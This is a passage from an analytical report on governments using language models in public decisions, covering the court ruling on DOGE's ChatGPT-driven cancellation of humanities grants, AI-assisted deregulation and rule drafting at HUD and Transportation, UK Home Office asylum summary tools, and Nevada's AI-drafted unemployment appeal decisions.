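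The government replied that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech and that a new administration can change priorities. McMahon accepted that Congress may limit what a programme pays for and that an administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But these grants were already in place, and Congress had set no rule against DEI. It had told NEH to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions "that have traditionally been underrepresented". DOGE was cancelling projects because they dealt with subjects that Congress had asked NEH to support.

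The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Courts allow the government to classify people by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. McMahon found that the government had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants for termination, through both Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's answers. The government argued for a more lenient test and said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon held that the terminations failed even that test, because DOGE had never compared the merit of any projects.

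Fox had asked the model to explain its answers, which helped the plaintiffs by giving them a written reason for each grant. With only yes-or-no answers, they would have had to infer from the pattern of results that race or religion had affected the choice. A language model's explanation is not a reliable account of how it reached an answer, but that mattered little in court because Fox had adopted the explanations as DOGE's own reasons.

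### Who is responsible for a model's answer

Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers argued that he had used the tool only to bring out the context in the descriptions, and that any classification by viewpoint therefore came from ChatGPT. This argument would have had some merit if officials had reviewed each answer and made their own decisions. Many offices use a model to sort files before a person looks at them.

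McMahon rejected the argument on the facts. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test that each grant had to pass. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which he had looked at ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox also defended ChatGPT's answers under oath, saying that the Colfax Massacre documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

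McMahon then wrote more broadly that when the government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. An agency therefore cannot escape a discrimination claim by showing that no official wrote the discriminatory reason, or that officials did not know how the model interpreted a key term. Fox admitted that he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, and McMahon counted this against the government.

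### The limits of the ruling

The ruling does not bar agencies from using language models to review grants. Most of its reasoning would still apply if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every description themselves. A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful, because McMahon objected to the test DOGE used, regardless of how well ChatGPT applied it. Even with a lawful test, DOGE would have lacked the authority to terminate the grants.

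The opinion therefore gives little guidance to an agency whose own officials use a model with a lawful test. It sets no standard for how accurate the model must be, how many of its answers a person must check, or whether the agency must tell applicants that it uses one. Such a standard would most likely have come from a ruling on the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which also governs how agencies make rules. McMahon did not decide that claim because recent Supreme Court orders had put her power to hear it in doubt and the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds. Her decision also does not bind other federal judges, because she sits on a trial court.

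### Reinstatement, payment and appeals

The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government also may not reallocate the money, according to *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Feldesman. The order required the government to withdraw its termination letters but not to pay grantees immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Grantees who remain unpaid may have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Even full payment may come too late for grantees whose year of leave has already passed to finish their projects as planned.

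The government had argued that the whole case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and this is probably its best argument on appeal. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belonged there. McMahon held that those orders did not cover claims based on the Constitution. If a higher court disagreed, the government could win without having to defend Fox's spreadsheets.

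WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that it was not clear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. Accounts published that month mention no stay and are too early to show how many grantees have been paid. The plaintiffs had filed a separate appeal in August 2025, after McMahon dismissed some of their claims, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gives 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

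## Repealing and drafting US federal rules

A federal agency can cancel a grant with a letter, but repealing a regulation normally requires a public procedure that takes months or years. Much of that work is writing, so officials who wanted to quickly repeal many rules saw a use for language models. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) traces the idea to November 2024, when Elon Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy set out a vision of AI-powered deregulation. Jordan Ascher is a lawyer at Governing for Impact, a left-leaning policy group, and a critic of the plans that followed.

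Two plans to use language models for federal rulemaking are fairly well documented. DOGE offered the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool called SweetREX, which picked out regulations to repeal and drafted the paperwork. The Department of Transportation planned to write new rules with Google's Gemini. Nobody has publicly traced a finished rule to either effort, so most of the evidence concerns how officials meant to use the models.

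### How agencies make and repeal rules

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out the usual process for making federal rules, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. Its preamble explains what the agency wants to do and why, and is followed by the proposed wording for the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people will have to obey. Anyone can then comment. The agency must answer the significant comments and publish a final rule with a full justification. Comments can number in the hundreds of thousands or even millions, and final rules often run to hundreds of pages (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the more important drafts before publication.

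Repealing a rule takes the same steps as issuing one. Members of Congress made this point in a March 2026 letter to the Transportation Department, which was preparing to remove parts of its civil-rights regulations without taking comments. The dispute did not involve AI, but the letter quotes the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) as covering "formulating, amending, or repealing" any rule (Office of Rep. Simon, 2026).

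Agencies can shorten the rulemaking process in limited circumstances, such as technical corrections or emergencies. An agency can issue a direct final rule for a change it expects nobody to oppose, and withdraw it if serious objections arrive. It can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterwards.

People affected by a rule can challenge it in court. Judges check that Congress authorised it, and they set it aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court set out the modern test in 1983, when it held that the Transportation Department had not justified repealing a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A new administration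 can change policy, but its reasons must pass this test.

### How SweetREX analysed a regulation

DOGE presented SweetREX at HUD in the summer of 2025. The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, its main developer, who was until recently a third-year student at the University of Chicago. He told colleagues that it ran mainly on Gemini, according to a WIRED report reproduced in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later obtained the slides and staff instructions through freedom-of-information requests.

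The released documents, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe software that processed regulations one section at a time. For each section, it fetched the text of the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority and gave the model the section and the statutes. The model's output included whether a statute required the section, the reasons, and a recommendation to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. The results went into a spreadsheet with one row per section.

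More than 8,000 words of prompts set out how the model should decide. HUD withheld the slides showing the prompts but released the nine criteria. Four are legal, such as whether a regulation "lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the underlying statutory authority". Three concern economic harm, including costs to private parties that appear to outweigh public benefits. The other two cover rules that merely repeat a statute and rules that classify people by race.

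The statutory text was much more useful to the model for the legal criteria than for the economic ones. To judge whether a HUD rule on lead paint in older housing costs more than it is worth, for example, an analyst needs figures on repair costs and on the harm to children. The slide that lists the model's inputs mentions only legal documents, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training to assess costs and benefits. It could give a confident answer without any relevant figures.

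Asking whether a statute requires a rule is also a problem, because Congress often lets an agency write the rules it thinks a programme needs without requiring any particular one. Such a rule is lawful, and an agency that wants to repeal it has to explain why it is no longer a good idea. The criteria included whether Congress had authorised each rule, which is closer to the right legal test, but reviewers first had to respond to a column headed "Statutorily Required".

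DOGE said it derived the criteria from an executive order of February 2025 and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop, for *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, that the decision only "vaguely articulates" the ways Congress can give authority to agencies, and that a language model could not make reasoned judgments about them. That may underrate current models, which can discuss a well-known case competently. But under *Loper Bright*, a court would give no special weight to HUD's reading of a statute, whether a lawyer or a model produced it.

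### Elimination as the default

Under the instructions to HUD staff, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". A reviewer who agreed with a deletion only had to select "agree". A reviewer who wanted to keep the section had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, then go through the section again for clauses to remove. A reviewer who wanted to delete a section that the model had recommended keeping had to write only one sentence.

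Recommendations to delete a section were also harder to check than recommendations to keep one. A recommendation to keep a section could cite the statutory provision that required it, and a reviewer could look that up in a few minutes. To confirm a deletion, the reviewer had to be sure that no statute required the section, including any statute that the regulation did not cite and the software had therefore never fetched. Staff also had to write more to reverse a wrong deletion than to reverse a wrong recommendation to keep.

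DOGE stressed that agency staff would "make all the decisions", and nothing in the instructions stopped a reviewer from rejecting every recommendation. Requiring written reasons also has some value, because it leaves a record of why a rule survived. But that record would contain very little about why a rule was repealed, and the agency has to justify repeals in court.

The role of lawyers in this first review is unclear. According to one slide, legal teams check the spreadsheet before submitting it for drafting. Programme staff were told only that DOGE would go over their changes with them, "and at times, with one or more attorneys when they are available". The spreadsheet had columns for recording that policy and legal review were complete, but the software did not read them, so it could draft a repeal that no lawyer had approved. Lawyers were, however, supposed to edit the draft before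 it went to OIRA.

From the finished spreadsheet, the software would produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and two drafts, one for a notice of proposed rulemaking and one for a direct final rule. DOGE said it provided both because the extra effort was minimal. Drafting both does take little extra effort, but the choice between them determines whether the public can comment before HUD issues the repeal. The instructions told reviewers to choose a proposed rule where a repeal might be controversial.

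### Twelve minutes for 100,000 comments

For repeals that went out for comment, SweetREX was to sort the comments into groups by argument. Lawyers would select the arguments they thought belonged in the final rule, and the software would email them a draft within a few minutes. One slide gives DOGE's estimate of the lawyers' time for each section of a regulation:

| Step | Hours without the tool | Hours with the tool |
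|---|---|---|
| Working out what statutes require | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting the proposed rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

FedScoop instead reports the claim as a cut from about 36 hours to 2.4 hours for reviewing 100,000 comments. Thirty-six hours would allow about 1.3 seconds to read and answer each comment by hand. The former Labor Department employee called the baseline "wildly incorrect" and said the work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly.

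FedScoop seems to have treated the total for all steps as the figure for comments alone. The slide's headline claims, a fifteenfold increase in output and a 93% saving in time, both exactly match a fall from 36 hours to 2.4. The lawyers' hours in the table fall by 96%, so the larger totals probably also include policy staff's time.

This correction makes DOGE's baseline look worse, because ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second each. However, the estimate is per section, and a proposed rule can cover many sections. If it covered 50, the lawyers would have 500 hours, or 18 seconds a comment. Many comments in large campaigns are also copies of the same letter, so the lawyers would not need to read every one. Even so, the numbers look like round guesses, because the same ten hours is given for three very different tasks. The slides also gave August and September as the dates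 for the comment and final-rule functions, so the savings for those steps were most likely forecasts rather than measurements.

The more worrying figure is the 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, that lawyers would spend on the comments with the tool. That is enough time to read a list of grouped arguments, but not to check whether the list is complete. A single comment from an engineer who has spotted a dangerous flaw can matter more legally than 50,000 form letters, and grouping the comments can lose it. DOGE's instruction to select arguments for the final rule is also risky, because an agency has to answer significant objections even if it does not want them in the rule.

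### What became of the recommendations

SweetREX was part of a larger DOGE plan to analyse around 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate about half of them by January 2026. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation of July 2025, reports that the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. It also reports complaints that the tool misread the law, but there is no count of the mistakes.

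*FAR from the APA*, a post by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, adds that DOGE reportedly used the tool to write all of the deregulatory documents at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The post does not name any of the rules, and a claim this sweeping needs better evidence.

Nobody has shown that HUD repealed a rule on SweetREX's recommendation. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that they do not settle the question, and neither does the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD's list of AI uses does not include SweetREX, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (FedScoop, October 2026) still described it as unclear whether HUD had ever used the tool. But three HUD employees had told the Washington Post that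 it had been used for reviews, so HUD most likely tried it on a large scale and then either did not use the results or used them without disclosing it.

HUD's workforce fell by 29% in 2025, according to GAO figures that FedScoop cites, so the department would have had fewer people to check the recommendations.

The idea has spread beyond HUD. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents.

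### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

The Transportation Department's plan went further, covering the writing of new rules as well as changes to old ones. ProPublica revealed it in January 2026, using internal records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules help keep aircraft safe and prevent gas pipeline explosions and derailments of trains carrying toxic chemicals.

In December 2025, more than 100 employees, including senior lawyers and heads of division, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. One of them recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. It is unclear what the percentage measured. Even if Gemini wrote 90% of the words, finding the evidence and deciding what the rule should require could still take most of the time.

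The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it appeared to lack the text for the Code of Federal Regulations. That text is the rule itself, and the rest of a notice explains it. A better prompt would probably have fixed this, since current models can draft regulatory wording. But keywords don't supply accident data, engineering studies or a decision about what the department wants, and without these a model can only produce a document that looks like a sound proposal.

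Another attendee remembered the presenter describing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". But an agency gives its reasons for a rule in the preamble, and a court examines those reasons when someone challenges the rule.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set the targets at a meeting in January. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and said that Gemini should be able to produce a draft rule within 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he also said that the department was "flooding the zone" and that its rules needed to be only "good enough," not perfect or even very good.

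Some rules only need to be good enough. Correcting an out-of-date address doesn't require two years of analysis, and courts ask for reasonable rules, not perfect ones. That standard is much harder to defend for pipeline safety. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules, and said that going fast and breaking things "means people are going to get hurt".

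Three people who were there said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations because employees would catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading that catches wrong dates and garbled sentences would not reveal that the model had left out the one crash investigation that undermines a rule. Rule writers with decades of experience would be the most likely to notice, but the department has fewer experienced people than it had. It lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in the first year of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers.

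### What has followed since January 2026

An employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but it had not published the rule at that point. No public report since then appears to have identified a published Transportation rule that Gemini drafted. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* describes a July 2026 discussion among experts whose examples were the sorting of public comments and the humanities grants.

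This is weak evidence that the plan stalled. The APA does not explicitly require an agency to disclose its use of a language model, so Gemini's text could already be in the Federal Register without anyone outside the department knowing. The plan may also have always been smaller than it sounded. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to write rules with AI at other agencies, and one of them thought it was "very much a marketing thing".

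In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a more ambitious plan, a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help draft laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The forecast is weak evidence of what would be possible in the United States, where agencies have to answer public comments and then defend their reasons in court.

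### Whether an agency can adopt a model's reasons

No court has decided whether an agency satisfies the APA when a language model writes the agency's reasons. The judge in the humanities case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, but she did not rule on the APA claim.

The argument for using language models to draft rules starts with the APA. Nothing in it prohibits agencies from using computational tools to gather evidence or even recommend policies, as Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel point out in a symposium on Notice & Comment. Agencies already depend on computer models to forecast pollution or traffic. The people who sign rules have also rarely written them. Junior staff and contractors write drafts, senior officials edit and approve them, and judges are reluctant to ask what any of these people privately thought. On this argument, whether a person or a model wrote the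 first draft should not matter if the published reasons are sound and the agency stands behind them.

Supporters of deregulation also see AI as a way to search dense regulations for rules that may lack clear authority from Congress. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, presented it this way at its February 2026 event, *Navigating Agency Authority via AI*. Agencies seldom have time to read everything they have issued, and some rules on the books belong to programmes that no longer exist. A model could produce a useful shortlist even if many of its suggestions were wrong, as long as someone examined each one properly.

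Opponents reply that the APA requires the agency itself to consider the relevant factors and the public's comments, and to keep an open mind until it has done so. In his article on the Transportation plan, Ascher calls it a reasonable but "untested" argument that an agency cannot do this by rubber-stamping or merely proofreading a model's output. He adds that courts have long insisted that an agency, not its computer, bears final responsibility for a policy decision.

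On Notice & Comment, the Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese gives the example of a chatbot that was asked about the national limit for ozone. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave confident reasons, which was easy because so much has already been written about ozone. An official who wanted 60 could paste the answer into a preamble, where it might read like the product of a long scientific review. But under the APA, an agency is supposed to weigh the evidence before it settles on a number. A model can supply reasons for a decision already made, and tends to do so if the prompt hints at the answer.

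Goodwin and Salem also object that models are trained on some racist and sexist text, and nobody can fully trace how it affects a particular answer. If prejudice shaped a recommendation, the agency would unknowingly have relied on a factor that Congress never intended it to consider. They argue that agencies should therefore buy AI for rulemaking through negotiated contracts that require information about training, because the faster procedure for commercial products limits what the government can demand.

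This objection seems weaker than the one about rubber-stamping. Human officials also have prejudices that courts cannot see, and judges deal with this by examining the agency's stated reasons and procedure. A judge reviewing a rule on truck brakes, for example, would learn very little from information about the model's training, and far more from knowing what the agency asked the model, what documents it supplied and what its staff changed.

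Much of the legal disagreement therefore concerns what officials did with a draft. The agency has a good case if specialists checked the evidence, considered alternatives and rewrote the reasons where they disagreed, even if Gemini wrote the first version, but a bad one if they only read it for typing errors. A challenger will usually struggle to prove which happened, so plans like DOGE's, which put a lawyer's time at half an hour for a proposed rule and 12 minutes for the comments, could become important evidence.

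### Prompts as part of the record

When a court reviews a rule, it looks at the administrative record, which is the material the agency considered in making its decision. Agencies normally leave internal drafts and advice out of the record so that staff can speak frankly. HUD relied on a similar principle when it withheld the SweetREX prompts, citing Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

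There is a good argument for treating some prompts differently. Courts already expect an agency to provide "a full analytical defense" of any model it uses to inform a rule, as Ascher notes, although that expectation developed around statistical and scientific models. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, the symposium post mentioned above, Jones and Ünel warn that agencies may sacrifice transparency for efficiency. Unlike a colleague's advice, the SweetREX prompts also set the test that the software applied to every regulation. One of the withheld slides is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". Depending on what the slide contains, the threshold could have determined the outcome for hundreds of sections before any HUD employee saw the spreadsheet.

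A sensible rule would be for agencies to disclose only the prompts that affected what they decided or which evidence and comments their officials saw. Disclosing every prompt would be excessive, since a judge does not need to know that a lawyer asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph.

The Office of Advocacy, an independent office inside the Small Business Administration that speaks up for small firms when other agencies write rules, has shown that disclosure is practical by publishing a set of its standing instructions to language models for analysing text, along with computer scripts that other agencies can adapt. The office's *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* presents this as a way to spread good practice. Outsiders can run the same instructions on the same document and see whether they push the model towards a particular conclusion. The office makes general claims about better analysis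 but gives no test results, so publication does not establish that the prompts work well. The stakes are also lower for this office than for HUD, because it comments on rules but does not issue or repeal them.

### Uses that officials can check

Some scholars who oppose the HUD and Transportation plans would still allow language models in rulemaking. In his essay on first principles, Ascher suggests using them to review research, explain competing views, draft objections to a proposal before the public comments on it, and improve the prose. He compares a model to a diligent junior employee whose work a manager has to check, and says an agency should not use one where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work without it. A lawyer can quickly tell whether a model has described one court case correctly, but checking a claim that a rule is consistent with all relevant cases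 means repeating the whole search. SweetREX's findings that no statute required a regulation also fail this test, because checking them means searching the statutes again.

Ascher also argues that the pace of rulemaking should depend on how many drafts staff can review. If a team of lawyers can properly examine one proposed rule a month, they cannot issue 50 just because a model writes each draft in 20 minutes, though they may issue somewhat more than before, since they no longer have to write the first draft themselves. He adds that reviewers should see the prompt alongside the draft so that they can tell whether a colleague steered the model towards an answer.

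Comment analysis is the hardest case to judge. Agencies have used software for it for years, and Coglianese told the July panel that contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. Unlike the older sorting tools, language models can summarise arguments and draft replies. A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is running a pilot that does both, according to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). EPA does not class the pilot as high-impact because, it says, the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. This is plausible if officials also read the comments, but if they read only the summaries, they will know about only the objections that the model included.

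At the same panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said officials could deliberately misuse a model by telling it to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender, much as DOGE had used ChatGPT to search for such subjects in humanities grants. There is no evidence that any agency has done this. It would be hard to detect from a final rule, because the agency would just leave the ignored comments unanswered, though anyone who had sent one could notice and sue.

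Agencies can test a tool for accidental omissions before they rely on it. Ascher suggests running it on the comments from an old rulemaking and comparing the result with the staff's analysis, or having staff pick out important comments on a new proposal and checking that the model found them too. The British government has similarly tested its own consultation tool against human analysts. Ascher's second method would take agency staff a few days of reading for each major rule, which is worthwhile because a court can strike down the whole rule over one significant comment that nobody answered.

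## Individual cases: British asylum claims and Nevada unemployment appeals

A mistake in one person's file affects only that person, who may have no lawyer and may never learn that a language model worked on the case, whereas thousands of people can read and object to a badly drafted rule that an agency publishes. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its guidance on other countries. Nevada has gone further by having a model draft decisions on unemployment appeals.

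### The Home Office pilots

An asylum caseworker has to decide whether someone would be in danger if they returned home. Much of the evidence comes from an interview with the claimant, and the transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a language model to summarise the transcript. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions.

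The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
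| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The Home Office chose offices for their availability rather than their representativeness, and caseworkers logged their own cases. The 23 minutes saved by the summaries was 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Of the 37 minutes saved by the search tool, caseworkers saved about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

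In the pilot, technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot therefore measured how caseworkers did with summaries that a specialist had approved, and the 23 minutes does not include the specialist's time. The Home Office has since rolled out the tool without the safeguard of checking each summary first.

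Even with this protection, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, though that is only six of 26 responses. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 65% wanted to keep using the tool, and 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports the 42% as the share who said they got the "correct" information, a more damaging claim than the survey supports. For the search tool, 79% were confident that its answers matched the country notes, but only 54% said they would keep using it.

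### Whether the tools affected decisions

The Home Office measured decision quality by having reviewers examine a sample of decisions from each group and record the results in Calibre, its quality-assurance system. Similar proportions passed with and without the tools, and the reviewers attributed no failures to ACS. The department concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

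It did not publish the sample sizes or the pass rates, so this conclusion is hard to assess. The summary pilot had only 95 comparison cases and 334 others. Even if reviewers had checked every case, and about half of decisions normally passed, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points could have been due to chance, so one extra bad decision in 20 caused by the tool would probably have gone unnoticed.

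Calibre is also an unreliable measure. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that, by his inspectors' calculation, 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office put the figure at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who do much of the quality assessment. In the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, only 28% of the senior caseworkers' checks on decisions gave a satisfactory score.

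The evidence on automation bias is weaker still. The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that it had influenced their decisions. People seldom notice this kind of influence on themselves. A better test would be to give caseworkers some summaries with known errors and count how many of the errors they catch.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Suppose a claimant says that police searched her flat in March and asked her brother in May where she was. If the summary gives the wrong month for the search, a caseworker who checks the transcript can see the conflict. If the summary is accurate but leaves out the questioning in May, nothing in it looks wrong, and the caseworker has no particular reason to look for the missing fact. The caseworker might then conclude that the police lost interest after March and refuse the claim.

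A model that summarises a transcript selects which facts to include, and that selection partly determines what the caseworker considers. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group similarly says that both tools "create new text" instead of just organising the original, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. Selecting facts is difficult because a detail may matter only alongside other evidence, such as a country note showing that police in the claimant's region usually question relatives before an arrest.

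A caseworker who conducted the interview is more likely to notice a detail missing from the summary. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, presumably one in which the same person does both. But the Home Office designed ACS partly to refresh caseworkers' memory of a case, so they may have forgotten the detail the summary leaves out.

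The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the tool simple, but some users said the lack of references reduced the time they saved. References would make statements in the summary much quicker to check, but they would not help anyone find a passage that the summary omits.

Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Sam Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

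A caseworker could still read a 50-page transcript in 49 minutes, at about a page a minute, and people read faster when they already know the outline. But the Home Office has not reported whether users read the whole transcript, and many caseworkers have a strong incentive to skim. In Tuckett's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. The department had raised its productivity targets in July 2025.

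### Results since the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers by July 2025. Norris said in one answer that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, but in another answer published on the same day, in *Asylum* (2026), he said that it was not yet operational. The pilot evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. The Home Office has not published that second evaluation.

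The best evidence on live summaries comes from freedom-of-information replies that Illingworth describes. Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, and Illingworth gives no outcome for the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise concerns get a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had one failed again. If all 56 came from the original 203, about 15% of all checked summaries failed both reviews.

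Open Rights Group points out that the failure rate is higher than in the pilot. The comparison is rough because the tests differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In the live checks, a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores two or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on this cannot make it fail. A summary with a serious omission could therefore pass if the specialist found it useful.

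The Home Office already has these scores, and publishing them would do much to show how often the tool leaves out something important.

Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Illingworth makes clear that this is an estimate, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. It is based on one summary for each of roughly 70,000 cases handled in four months. That is probably too many, because fewer than 50,000 cases were waiting for a first decision in November 2025 and some of the cases handled would not have needed a new summary. But even if the department produced only 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 1% of them, compared with its 2% target for routine checks on decisions.

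Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. More than seven live summaries probably had problems, since specialists failed 45 of the 203 summaries they checked. Busy caseworkers may not bother to report errors, and they cannot report omissions they have not noticed.

Tuckett found that the search tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used in his summer 2025 survey, just over half agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. He also found that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, though managers said they had dealt with this. An approved tool with checks is at least easier to supervise than improper use of chatbots.

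### What asylum claimants are told

The Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used either tool. Norris said in April 2026 that the department did not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told".

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, so the people most likely to notice an omission cannot check for one. A claimant who told the interviewer that police came twice would notice immediately if only one visit appeared in the summary. Showing claimants the summary would take some time and perhaps an interpreter, but it would be a better safeguard than checking a small sample.

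Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concluded that the department's approach was probably unlawful, partly because data protection law gives people a right to correct inaccurate information about themselves. This is the view of lawyers working for a campaign group, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A caseworker's private notes can also contain mistakes that a claimant never sees, but a system that writes a summary for every case should be held to a higher standard because the same weakness can affect thousands of claims.

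The inspector may examine the tools again. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), published in late October, says that his office asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but had not committed to an investigation. The group wants the tools suspended. The Home Office says that the tools only help caseworkers find information in interview records and policy, and that it will publish updated evaluations.

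### Nevada's draft decisions

In Nevada, a worker who is refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). The referee holds a hearing with the worker and often the employer, then writes a decision that sets out the facts and applies the law. DETR signed a contract with Google in August 2024 for a tool to draft these decisions.

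After a virtual hearing, DETR sends the transcript and documentary evidence to the tool. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law-journal post, says the tool was to use retrieval-augmented generation with the department's records. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the model then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim and explains the reasons for it. A referee has to check the draft before DETR issues the decision.

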